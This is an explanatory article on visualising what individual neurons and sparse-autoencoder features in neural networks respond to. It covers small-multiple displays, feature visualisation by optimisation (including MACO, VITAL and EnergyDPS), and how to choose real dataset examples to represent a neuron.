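# Visualising what individual neurons respond to: feature visualisations, sorted activations and small multiples

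## Neurons, activations and the idea of small multiples

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as the name of a dog breed or a likely next word. It does this through a long series of simple calculations, and anyone with a copy of the network can read every number they produce. Working out what those numbers mean is much harder, because developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally.

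One family of visual methods gets around this by pairing each of the network's small detectors with a picture of what it responds to, then placing many such pictures side by side. The methods were first developed for image networks, where a picture is the obvious choice. Researchers later adapted them to language models, using snippets of text instead of pictures.

### Neurons, layers and channels

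A neuron, also called a unit, takes in numbers from the previous stage of the network, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is a number called the neuron's activation for a given input to the network. A large activation means the neuron "fires" strongly. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever the input.

Suppose a neuron receives the numbers 2, 1 and 4, and its weights are 0.5, −1 and 1. The weighted sum is 1 − 1 + 4 = 4, so the activation is 4. If the incoming numbers are 2, 3 and 0 instead, the sum is 1 − 3 + 0 = −2. Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces any negative sum with zero, so in those networks the activation is 0.

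Neurons at the same stage of the calculation form a layer, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports on thousands of hours spent studying single neurons, with examples from InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. The network's early layers contain detectors for edges and curves. Later layers combine these into detectors for things like floppy ears and wheels. One car detector, for instance, combines earlier detectors so that it fires when its patch of the image has windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

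An image network of this sort runs the same detectors at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) therefore describes a layer's activations as a cube. Two axes give the position in the image, across and down, and the third gives the detector. A neuron is a single cell of the cube, which is one detector at one position. A channel is the sheet of neurons formed by applying one detector at every position, so its neurons all share the same weights.

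A layer with 14 positions across, 14 down and 500 channels would have 98,000 neurons but only 500 different detectors. These numbers are realistic, since *Building Blocks* describes a layer as having tens of thousands of neurons and hundreds of channels.

The cube can be cut by channel or by position. The sheet for one channel works as a heatmap. If the channel detects floppy ears, for example, its sheet lights up over the ears when laid on a photograph of a dog. The column at one position holds one number from every channel, and this list of numbers is the position's activation vector.

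Researchers use these words loosely. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) uses "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably, and many authors write "neuron" when they mean a channel. For example, InceptionV1's well-known "neuron 4e:55" is channel 55 of layer mixed4e, and it has a copy at every position in that layer.

In a language model, the activations form a rectangle rather than a cube. The text is a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the layers that contain neurons apply the same weights at each token separately. A layer of 512 neurons therefore produces 10,240 activations for a 20-token sentence, one for each neuron at each token.

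*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "neuron" only where something in the network's design singles out individual numbers, as ReLU does by acting on each one separately. A word embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word, has no such step, so its entries are not neurons in this sense. Someone could mix the entries together and undo the mixing in the next set of weights, and the model would behave identically. There is therefore little reason to expect a single entry to mean anything, or to visualise it.

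### The same numbers with and without pictures

Take a photograph of a spaniel on a lawn and one position near the animal's head. With eight channels in place of several hundred, an invented activation vector might read:

(0.0, 3.1, 0.2, 0.0, 7.4, 0.0, 5.8, 1.1)

Anyone can see that the fifth entry is the largest. Nobody can tell from the list what the fifth channel detects, and its neighbours are no help, since the order of the channels is an accident of training. Here is the same vector with a picture beside each entry, described in words:

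| Channel | Activation | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | spokes of a wheel |
| 2 | 3.1 | brown fur |
| 3 | 0.2 | a curved edge |
| 4 | 0.0 | a row of windows |
| 5 | 7.4 | a drooping ear |
| 6 | 0.0 | rippling water |
| 7 | 5.8 | a dog's snout |
| 8 | 1.1 | grass |

The pictures make the vector readable. At this position, the network has detected an ear, a snout and some fur, with a trace of grass and nothing resembling a vehicle. The numbers are unchanged, so everything the reader has gained comes from the pictures, and a misleading picture would lead the reader to a wrong interpretation just as easily. *Building Blocks* calls this kind of display, when sorted by activation, a semantic dictionary.

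### Small multiples

A grid of neuron pictures is a small multiple, an older type of graphic in which little charts or images share one design and sit side by side. In *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information*, the statistician Edward Tufte compares small multiples to the frames of a movie. Every frame shows the same combination of variables, while one further variable, such as the year, changes from frame to frame.

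One of his examples shows the ages of the herring that fishermen caught in each year from 1908 to 1913. Herring spawned in enormous numbers in 1904, and those fish dominate the catch as four-year-olds in the 1908 chart, as five-year-olds in the 1909 chart, and so on. Because the bulge moves up by a year in each chart, a reader can tell that it is a single unusual generation. A reader who had only the 1908 chart might conclude that catches usually contain that many four-year-olds.

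Tufte calls well-designed small multiples "inevitably comparative", and in a later book, *Envisioning Information* (1990), he wrote that the question at the heart of quantitative reasoning is "compared to what?" Readers who see a chart on its own have to compare it with others from memory. Small multiples place the charts side by side and keep the design constant, so readers can focus on the differences in the data.

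The scale of small multiples should also stay the same across panels. For charts, BetterEvaluation, an online resource for people who evaluate programmes, recommends giving all the vertical axes the same maximum and minimum. If one panel runs from 0 to 10 and its neighbour from 0 to 1,000, two bars of equal height stand for amounts that differ by a factor of a hundred. Designers sometimes give each panel its own scale to compare the shapes of curves, but then heights can't be compared across panels.

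For neuron pictures, the closest equivalent to a common axis is a common procedure. Every picture should be made with the same method and settings and shown at the same size; otherwise a visible difference between two panels may come from the procedure rather than the neurons. Activations are harder to compare. Each channel has its own weights and therefore its own usual range, so an activation of 5 might be routine for one channel and unusually high for another. Bars on a common axis would compare the raw sizes correctly but wouldn't show which activation is unusual for its channel.

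Experiments on ordinary charts give some idea of how well people read such grids. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Animation and Small Multiples for Trend Visualization*, Brehmer, Lee and colleagues (2019) had 96 crowdworkers compare trends on their phones. Those who saw small multiples finished faster than those who saw an animation, but were slightly less confident in their answers.

In an experiment by Hosseinpour and colleagues, however, accuracy fell steadily on every task as the number of panels rose. *The Now and Then* (Purdue, Bertini and Tory, 2026) reviews this experiment and another study, which found that position and length worked better than colour for comparing values across panels. In their own experiments, Purdue and colleagues used grids of line charts and marked the current value inside each chart by the size of a symbol, which helped people find the large current values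 28% faster. Designs that built the current value into its chart did better overall than designs that placed it apart.

All of this concerns line charts and scatterplots, so applying it to neuron pictures is a guess, though a fairly safe one. It suggests showing each activation as a bar or a size next to its picture, rather than as a faint tint or in a separate list of numbers. It also suggests not showing all 500 channels at once.

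### One neuron or one input

Small multiples of neurons can be arranged in two ways that look much alike but are useful for different questions. A small invented table shows the difference. Each row is a photograph, each column is a channel, and each entry is the channel's strongest activation anywhere in the photograph.

| Photograph | Channel 2 | Channel 5 | Channel 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel on a lawn | 3.1 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
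| Parked car | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.2 |
| Tabby cat | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Basset hound | 2.7 | 8.8 | 0.0 |

Reading down a column gives the one-neuron display, which shows many pictures for one neuron or channel and is meant to determine what it responds to. Channel 5 fires for the basset hound and the spaniel, very weakly for the cat, and almost not at all for the car. This suggests that it responds to drooping ears, or perhaps to dogs in general, which these four photographs cannot rule out.

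The approach is older than artificial networks of this kind. In the 1950s the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found one cell that responded strongly to edges at a particular angle. Neuroscientists call the images that excite a cell its preferred stimuli. For artificial networks, Nguyen and colleagues describe a common practice of collecting the nine real images that activate a unit most. Researchers can also synthesise images that activate the unit, and often show both kinds together.

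Each row is a one-input display. For a single photograph, it shows one picture for each of many neurons, along with how strongly each neuron fires, so that readers can see what the network detects in that photograph. The list for the spaniel's head was one such display.

The one-input display depends on earlier work on individual neurons, because someone has to choose a picture for channel 5 before it can appear next to the number 7.4. That one picture has to represent everything in the column. Studying channel 5, however, doesn't require any particular photograph of a spaniel. Someone who confuses the two displays can mistake nine varied pictures for one neuron for nine things that the network found in the photograph.

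### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Olah and colleagues report that InceptionV1's 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A one-input display that represented this neuron by a cat's face would therefore show that face for a photograph of a car. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that changing the neuron's activation affects the network's behaviour towards each thing it responds to.

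Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a car. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, which is a weighted mixture of neurons, and the directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in tiny networks that had room for only two features without overlap. These networks stored more than two when each feature was absent from most inputs. Superposition would make neurons polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons can also arise without it, as Shi, Li and colleagues note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

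Dictionary learning is a search for such directions. It approximates every activation vector **x** as a sum of a few entries from a long list,

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d₁** + f₂**d₂** + f₃**d₃** + …

where **b** is a constant, each **d** is a direction, and each f measures how active that direction is on the current input. Most of the f's should be zero on any one input.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that performs dictionary learning. Its encoder converts an activation vector into the f's, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the total size of the f's. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on a 512-neuron layer of a small language model, and studied a set of 4,096 features most closely.

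Both displays also work for these features. Bricken and colleagues published a collection that shows, for each feature, a set of text passages that activate it, as the one-neuron display does for a neuron. They also published a view of 25 texts that lists all the features active on each token.

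## Making a picture of a neuron by optimisation

A display like the spaniel table needs a picture for every channel. One way to make such a picture is to start with an image of random noise and have a computer gradually adjust the pixels until the chosen neuron fires strongly. Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced this method in 2009 under the name activation maximisation, as Nguyen and colleagues recount. Researchers also call it feature visualisation, a term they use for the finished pictures too.

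### From noise to a picture

The method relies on gradients. The gradient of a neuron's activation gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter. Developers also use gradients to train a network, but in training the images stay the same and the weights change. Here the weights stay the same and the image changes:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
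2. Run the network on the image and record the neuron's activation.
3. Work backwards through the layers to find the gradient of that activation for every pixel.
4. Change each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop once the activation is high enough or the allotted steps run out.

Suppose a neuron reads only three pixels, with weights 0.5, −1 and 1. Brightness is measured relative to mid-grey, so negative values are darker than grey. If the pixels start at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, the activation is 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.4. For a neuron this simple, the gradient is the list of weights. Adding a tenth of the gradient to the image changes the pixels to 0.25, 0 and 0.5 and raises the activation to 0.625. In a deep network the gradient depends on the current image, so the computer must recalculate it at every step.

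*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows the process for unit 11 of layer mixed4a in GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). Its four frames run from pure noise at step 0, through steps 4 and 48, to the finished picture at step 2,048. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so this picture needed about two thousand of each.

### The objective

Most versions of the method look for the image

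**x\*** = argmax over **x** of [ a(**x**) − λR(**x**) ]

Here **x** is an image, written as a list of pixel values, and a(**x**) is the activation it produces. R(**x**) is a regulariser, a penalty that grows as the image becomes less like a natural one, and λ (lambda) sets the weight of that penalty. "Argmax" means the image that makes the expression in brackets largest, and **x\*** is that image.

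Without the penalty (λ = 0), the three-pixel neuron has no best image, because moving the pixels further in the direction of its weights always raises the activation. If R is the sum of the squared pixel values, the best image at λ = 0.5 is 0.5, −1 and 1, the same as the neuron's weights. At λ = 5 it is 0.05, −0.1 and 0.1, which is almost plain grey.

No such formula exists for a neuron deep inside a network, and the procedure finds a good image rather than the best one. Starting from different noise often produces much the same picture, which is a drawback when a neuron responds to several kinds of thing.

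### What to maximise

The activation a(**x**) can be that of a single neuron or the average over a whole channel. A single neuron's activation depends on only a patch of the image, so the gradient is zero everywhere else and the neuron's pattern can appear only in that patch. With a channel average, the pattern raises a(**x**) wherever it appears, so it tends to repeat across the picture. *Feature Visualization* optimises a channel for most of its images. This suits a semantic dictionary, where one picture has to represent the same detector wherever it fires.

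The target can also be a direction that mixes several channels. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added together a channel that responds to black and white and one that responds to mosaics, they got a black-and-white mosaic. They also tried random directions, which often gave meaningful-looking pictures, though less often than single channels did. Maximising a whole layer produces the DeepDream images, which exaggerate whatever the layer detects.

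To make a picture of an output class, such as "hartebeest", an optimiser can maximise either the class's logit or its probability. The logit is the network's raw score for the class. The softmax function calculates the probability by comparing the logits of all the classes. If three classes each have a logit of 2, each has a probability of one third. Lowering the other two logits to −2 raises the first class's probability to about 96%, although the evidence for it hasn't changed. An optimiser can therefore make "hartebeest" more probable by removing signs of other animals instead of adding signs of a hartebeest. *Feature Visualization* reports that optimising logits produces better-looking pictures, but leaves open whether this is the reason.

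Nguyen and colleagues see an advantage in softmax. An image that maximises the hartebeest logit is likely to excite the impala output too, since the animals look alike, and may not show what is distinctive about either. The same applies to similar channels within a layer. Optimising raw activation shows what a detector responds to, while optimising softmax shows what it responds to that its neighbours don't. A display of many detectors side by side could use either, but should not mix them.

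### Why the picture turns into noise

Without a regulariser, the procedure usually produces an image resembling television static. Nguyen and colleagues show an example made for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, although no person would recognise it as one.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and photographs make up a minute share of the possible combinations. Training shapes the network's behaviour on photographs but not on most other images. The optimiser can reach those other images, where it finds fine patterns that change from one pixel to the next and whose tiny effects add up to a large activation. Adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, depend on the same weakness.

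The network's design contributes to the problem. Many layers apply their detectors only at every second position, or merge neighbouring positions into one. Some pixels then feed into more calculations than their neighbours and receive larger gradients. This gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern, and each step adds a little of that pattern to the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert consider this an important part of the explanation but not all of it.

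### Remedies for the noise

The most direct remedy is to penalise fine detail. Total variation, a common choice for R, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so static scores higher than a clear sky. Jason Yosinski and colleagues got a similar effect in 2015 by blurring the image slightly at every step. Both methods also suppress edges, which the neuron may be detecting. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, reduces this side effect a little.

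Randomly shifting and rotating the image before each step favours patterns that still activate the neuron after small movements. If the image moves by a pixel or two, a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops activating the neuron, while a drooping ear can still activate it. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

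The same recipe also uses a Fourier transform to represent the image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, instead of separate pixels. The optimiser adjusts the strength of each wave, with a scaling that lets broad waves change faster. The objective and the range of possible images stay the same, but large shapes form early, and fine detail builds up only where the gradient points the same way for many steps. The recipe also separates colour values that usually rise and fall together in photographs. It isn't clear whether these changes only speed up the search or also lead it to a different image.

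The strongest remedy is a learned prior, in which a second network restricts the search to realistic images. Nguyen and colleagues trained a generator G that turns a code **h** of 4,096 numbers into an image. They then optimised the code instead of the pixels:

**h\*** = argmax over **h** of [ a(G(**h**)) − λR(**h**) ]

The search now considers only images that the generator can draw, and the results look the most like photographs. Pixel-based methods tend to scatter pieces of bell pepper across the picture, whereas the generator draws a whole pepper. But the classifier may have learned to detect only shiny green skin. In that case the generator added the rest of the pepper, and a viewer can't tell this from the picture.

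### Causes, companions and borrowed detail

Photographs are more realistic than optimised images, but optimisation can separate what makes a neuron fire from what merely accompanies it. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires for a photograph of a bird on a branch. The photograph can't show whether the neuron responds to the bird or the branch, and a hundred similar photographs may not help if birds usually sit on branches. When an optimiser starts from noise, nothing pushes it to add a branch unless the branch raises the activation.

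That argument weakens as the prior gets stronger. A generator that has learned from photographs of birds on branches may well add a branch that the neuron ignores. A stronger prior makes the picture clearer, but more of the picture comes from the prior. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a scale from unregularised noise to real photographs. Towards the noisy end, the problem is instead that the network may not process such odd images the way it processes photographs.

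An essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems objects that researchers choose a point on this scale by adjusting their methods until the pictures make sense to them. Neurons do respond to the fine patterns that regularisers remove, and nobody has ruled out that networks use those patterns to classify real photographs. The essay concludes that the pictures can suggest what a neuron detects but can't confirm it, and that understandable pictures are not evidence that the network itself is understandable.

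This is a serious objection to drawing general conclusions from a gallery of attractive images. It matters less for a claim about one neuron, because someone who sees a drooping ear in a picture can test that interpretation with new photographs.

### MACO and the move to larger networks

The 2017 recipe worked well on GoogLeNet but poorly on later, larger networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues examined pictures the recipe made for a vision transformer (ViT), a type of network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. These pictures contained far more fine detail than photographs do, but pictures made for older networks did not.

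Their method, MACO, also uses the Fourier description. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). People recognise objects mainly from the phases. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and lets the optimiser change only the phases. Fixing the magnitudes prevents too much fine detail, so the objective omits λ and R. Besides this, MACO uses only random crops and a little added noise.

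Fel and colleagues checked whether other classifiers could recognise class pictures made for a ViT. One of them, VGG16, correctly classified 50% of the MACO pictures and 30% of those from the 2017 recipe. In a test, the MACO pictures also helped people predict a network's responses, but the older pictures did not.

They also measured how much realism lowers the class score. On another transformer, FlexiViT, the full method reached an average score of 5.1. Without the crops, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas, the score rose to 11.7, but the pictures moved further from real images of the class. MACO's prior is at least modest, since an average of wave strengths contains no ears or wheels that could carry over into a picture.

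### VITAL: matching real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes an image whose activations in several layers are distributed like those of real reference images, instead of maximising the activation. For an output class, the references are 50 random training photographs of that class. For a neuron inside the network, they are the 50 patches of training photographs that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

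VITAL matches activations one channel at a time. It sorts a channel's activations over all positions in the new image, does the same for each reference image, and averages the sorted reference lists. It then pushes the new image's largest activation towards the largest in the averaged list, the second towards the second, and so on. Suppose a channel that responds to ears has activations of 9, 8, 7 and 6 at four positions in the new image, because there is an ear at each. If the averaged list for real dogs is 8, 1, 0 and 0, the matching can keep the first ear but pushes the other three out of the image, whereas plain maximisation would have kept all four.

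Matching alone would bring back the bird's branch, because the references also contain whatever usually surrounds the object. When VITAL pictures an inner neuron, it therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. The score comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that traces the target neuron's activation back through the network to estimate how much each earlier neuron contributed. In one example, a background channel is highly active in a photograph but contributes nothing to an ear detector, so VITAL leaves the background out of the picture.

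Görgün and colleagues tested whether the pictures are recognisable by giving them to CLIP, a separate model that matches images with descriptions. The table shows how often CLIP picked the right class out of the thousand in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

| Images | Made for ResNet50 | Made for ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 recipe | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| MACO | 12.9% | 17.5% |
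| DeepInversion | 29.9% | not applicable |
| VITAL | 66.6% | 56.0% |
| Real photographs | 69.1% | 65.8% |

DeepInversion, an older method that also uses statistics of the network's activations, can picture only classes. On ResNet50 it beat VITAL on one measure, the FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better, and DeepInversion scored 36, VITAL 59 and MACO 361.

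Generated pictures for neurons inside ResNet50 were compared with the 50 real images that activate each neuron most. Across 90 neurons, VITAL's pictures produced the higher activation in about 56% of pairings with a real image, compared with 31% for the 2017 recipe and 26% for MACO. So the two methods designed to maximise activation usually did worse than the top real images, at least on this network. In one study, 58 participants rated VITAL's pictures above the alternatives. In another, 42 participants used them to predict the responses of inner neurons with 95% accuracy, compared with 89% for MACO.

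These gains depend on the reference images. When Görgün and colleagues mixed 20 images from outside the class into the references, CLIP's accuracy fell from 67% to 47%. ResNet50 still assigned almost every picture to the intended class, so its classifications did not reveal the drop in quality. VITAL also struggles with complicated scenes, such as an ambulance, and sometimes loses local structure, as in its picture of a Persian cat. A VITAL picture is also partly a summary of its reference photographs. If a misleading object appears alongside the subject throughout those photographs, only the relevance scores keep that object out of the picture.

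### EnergyDPS: sampling instead of maximising

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method and questions whether the highest-scoring image is worth finding, because that image can be quite unlike the images that typically score well. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 40 tails.

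Their method, EnergyDPS, draws samples from an adjusted version of the natural images:

q(**x**) = p(**x**) × exp(β s(**x**)) / Z

Here p(**x**) is the probability of an image among natural images, s(**x**) is the activation, β sets how strongly activation counts, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If two images are equally common in nature and have activations of 6 and 2, a β of 0.5 makes the first exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the second. Of all the distributions with the same average activation, this one is the closest to natural images as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Maximising the older objective amounts to finding the peak of such a distribution, with the regulariser as a crude stand-in for p.

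Nobody can write down p for natural images, so EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in many small steps. At each step, the model estimates the finished image. EnergyDPS runs the network under study on that estimate and uses the gradient of the activation to nudge the image to increase the activation. The nudging stops when the activation passes a preset cap.

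Sampling images at different activation strengths can show things that a picture of the maximum misses. For one feature of the image model DINOv3, samples with low activations showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often without a ball. Samples with high activations consistently contained a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied, so a picture of the maximum alone would have suggested that the feature detects only balls.

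Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 100 random features from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, trained on one layer of DINOv3. They adjusted each method to reach a similar activation, so that none could score higher by producing attractive images unrelated to the feature. On QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.58 and MACO 0.42. DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce activating images, scored 0.33.

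Raters then scored, from 1 to 4, how clearly four images of each feature shared a concept, without knowing which method had made them. All four human raters and both AI raters ranked EnergyDPS first. The human raters' averages ranged from 2.3 to 3.6 for EnergyDPS and from 1.0 to 2.8 for MACO, so they agreed much more on which method was best than on how much better it was.

The lead over MACO should be treated with some caution, because Zhou and colleagues describe their MACO baseline as optimising pixels directly, whereas the original changes only the phases and might have done better. The ratings also measure whether the pictures share a clear concept, but not whether that concept is the right one. The prior affects the result too. The QualiCLIP score dropped from 0.58 to 0.48 with a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. Because a diffusion model is a strong prior,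 the question about the generator's bell pepper also applies to it.

### Picturing SAE features

The same procedures work for the features of a sparse autoencoder. With the encoder attached to the network, the gradient runs from the chosen feature back through the encoder and the network to the pixels.

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) gives a complete recipe close to the one from 2017. It penalises total variation and large pixel values, and randomly shifts, scales and rotates the image. For one feature of a small classifier, ResNet-18, the image began as noise, then showed circular shapes, and then the dimpled surface of a golf ball.

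SAE features seem to make better targets than neurons in some networks. Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS to make images for 100 random neurons and 100 random features from DINOv3, and had the language model GPT-5.4 rate the images on the same four-point scale. 74% of the features scored above the threshold for success, compared with 28% of the neurons. The gap is large, though ratings from a single AI model are weak evidence.

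Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, found an even larger gap for a ViT. They took the six units that contributed most to a prediction, used MACO to make one picture that activated all six, and checked whether the network put the picture in the original class. It did so 99% of the time when the units were SAE features and 11% when they were neurons. The benefit depends on the type of network. For ResNet-50, which is not a transformer, the figure was lower with SAE features (83%) than with neurons (92%). Each picture combines six units, so the result can't show how well a picture represents a single feature.

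### The cost of a whole layer

A display needs only one picture per channel, so the 500-channel layer in the earlier example would need 500 pictures. On an H100, a powerful data-centre chip, Zhou and colleagues measured 48 seconds per image for MACO and 96 for EnergyDPS. The whole layer would therefore take about 7 hours with MACO and 13 with EnergyDPS. VITAL takes two to three minutes per inner neuron, or 17 to 25 hours for the layer.

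This only has to be done once, since the same 500 pictures can be used for every photograph examined later. The work is also easy to split among several chips. But for a large dictionary, such as an SAE with 131,072 features, making one EnergyDPS image per feature would take a single chip about 146 days.

Zhou and colleagues report that searching ImageNet for the images that activate a feature most takes 4,252 seconds. This is longer than optimising a picture, but one pass through the photographs gives the activations of every channel in the layer. Divided among 500 channels, the search takes less than nine seconds per channel.

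## Choosing real examples to stand for a neuron

The other common kind of picture for a neuron is the dataset example, a real photograph that makes it fire, found by searching a collection such as ImageNet. Because dataset examples are real photographs, they show how the network responds to the sort of image it handles in normal use. A neuron may fire on thousands of photographs while a display has room for nine, and two sensible ways of choosing the nine can suggest different meanings for the neuron.

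### From a dataset to a grid

For one channel of an image network, the usual procedure is:

1. Run every image in the dataset through the network.
2. For each image, record the channel's highest activation at any position, and note the position.
3. Rank the images by that activation.
4. Choose which images to show, most often the ones at the top.
5. Crop each image to the region that affects the neuron at the noted position, or mark that region on the full image.
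6. Lay the results out in a grid, all at the same size.

A channel in a 14-by-14 layer has 196 activations for each photograph, so step 2 keeps only one number per photograph. Otherwise, one photograph of a litter of puppies could fill the whole grid.

A program can find the top nine examples for each channel by keeping a short running list and discarding the other activations. Choosing weaker examples later requires storing more activations. For 500 channels and a million images, that means 500 million numbers, or about two gigabytes at four bytes each, which is still a small amount of storage.

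The procedure is still in everyday use. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied it in *NeuronEye* to the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on a model that answers questions about images. They first discarded features that fired on too few different images. For each remaining feature, they took the images with the strongest activation, found the patches where it was strongest, and had another model write a short label for what those patches shared.

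The grid of nine goes back at least to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which studied an eight-layer ImageNet classifier. Zeiler and Fergus showed the nine strongest activations of each channel because several images, such as dogs in different poses, can show how much a pattern may vary and still excite the channel, while a single image can't. A single top image is also unstable. When they followed a channel's strongest image during training, the picture sometimes changed abruptly because a different photograph now activated the channel most strongly.

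### Showing where the neuron fired

One fifth-layer channel that Zeiler and Fergus examined responded to grass in the background. The nine image patches they found for it seemed to have little in common, and a viewer who looked only at the foreground objects would have missed the grass.

To show which structures in a patch produced the activation, Zeiler and Fergus put a second picture beside it. They made this picture by setting every activation in the layer to zero except the one under study, then running the network's steps in reverse, layer by layer, back to the pixels. The result looks like a faint fragment of the photograph that keeps mainly the structures responsible for the activation. They also slid a grey square across some photographs and found that the channel's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure in the fragment.

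Most displays now use a simpler method, such as a crop or a heat map. A crop enlarges the relevant detail but removes the surroundings. In deep layers, the region that affects a neuron can cover most of the photograph, so cropping barely narrows down what the neuron responds to. A heat map keeps the surroundings but is coarse, since each cell of a 14-by-14 sheet covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image. It also shows the positions of the neurons that fired, and the pixels that made them fire may lie some way outside those cells. An independent InceptionV1 viewer, with pages such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, shows ten top images both in full and cropped, next to an optimised image.

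Neurons differ in their usual range of activation, so it helps to print what is normal for the neuron alongside each picture's activation. *LINE* (2026), which describes a method for naming neurons, shows each neuron's top four images with that neuron's 99th-percentile activation, the level that only 1% of the dataset exceeds. This level ranges from 0.87 to 2.46 among the neurons shown.

### Strongest examples or the whole range

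The number of pictures per neuron varies widely. *LINE* uses four. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses a three-by-three grid, although the viewer is an AI model instead of a person. The model also receives a list of the nine activation strengths and completes a sentence about what the neuron responds to. The *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* has up to 100 images for each of 2,560 neurons in an image model. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), earlier work suggests that using more than five to ten top examples brings little improvement.

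That may be because top examples tend to repeat one another. They can leave out some of what a channel responds to, as an invented case shows. A channel fires on 10,000 of the 1,000,000 photographs in a dataset. In 7,000 of these it fires most strongly at a dog's drooping ear, and in the other 3,000 at a leather handbag. Its activation can reach 10 for ears but never exceeds 6 for handbags. The table divides the activation range into five equal bands.

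| Activation | Ears | Handbags | Share of handbags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 to 8 | 800 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 to 6 | 1,500 | 500 | 25% |
| 2 to 4 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 0 to 2 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 38% |

The thousand images that activate this channel most strongly all show ears, so a top-nine grid shows nine ears. A viewer would conclude with some confidence that the channel detects ears, and would be wrong about 30% of the photographs on which it fires. Drawing at random from near the top doesn't help. *Circuit Insights* describes a method called MaxAct\*, which stores the 1,000 strongest activations of each feature and picks 15 of them, but for this channel all 15 would be ears.

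Taking three pictures from each band also gives 15, and on average about three of them show handbags. The chance of getting no handbags is about 3%.

Nine pictures drawn at random from all 10,000 would do nearly as well at finding handbags, missing them only 4% of the time. But only 200 of the 10,000 are in the strongest band, so 83% of such grids would include none of them, and the viewer would not see what activates the channel most. Drawing from the full million would be much worse, because 91% of grids would contain no pictures that make the channel fire.

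Showing three pictures from each band makes the bands look equally common, even though the bottom band holds 4,000 photographs and the top one 200. Printing the number of photographs beside each band corrects this impression.

Bricken and colleagues adopted this kind of sampling for their SAE features because they thought their own earlier work had relied too much on top examples. They write that many polysemantic neurons appear to respond to one thing at the top of their activation range, while the other things they respond to show up at lower activations. They divided the range from zero to each feature's maximum into 11 equal intervals. A member of the team scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons for how well they made sense, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals. A score of 0 meant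 that the scorer couldn't form a hypothesis, and scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

### What weak activations mean

Weak activations are harder to interpret than strong ones. One of Bricken and colleagues' features responds to Arabic script. When its activation is above 5, 98% of the tokens are Arabic, but when it is barely active, only 25% are. That is still almost 200 times the normal rate, since Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the remaining tokens may appear because the feature's direction is slightly off, so they don't necessarily indicate a second meaning.

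Strong activations also affect the model's output more, which is a reason to weight each example by its activation. In the invented case, if every photograph's activation is at the middle of its band, handbags account for 30% of the channel's photographs but 23% of its total activation. They matter somewhat less than the raw count suggests, but a fair description of the channel still has to include them.

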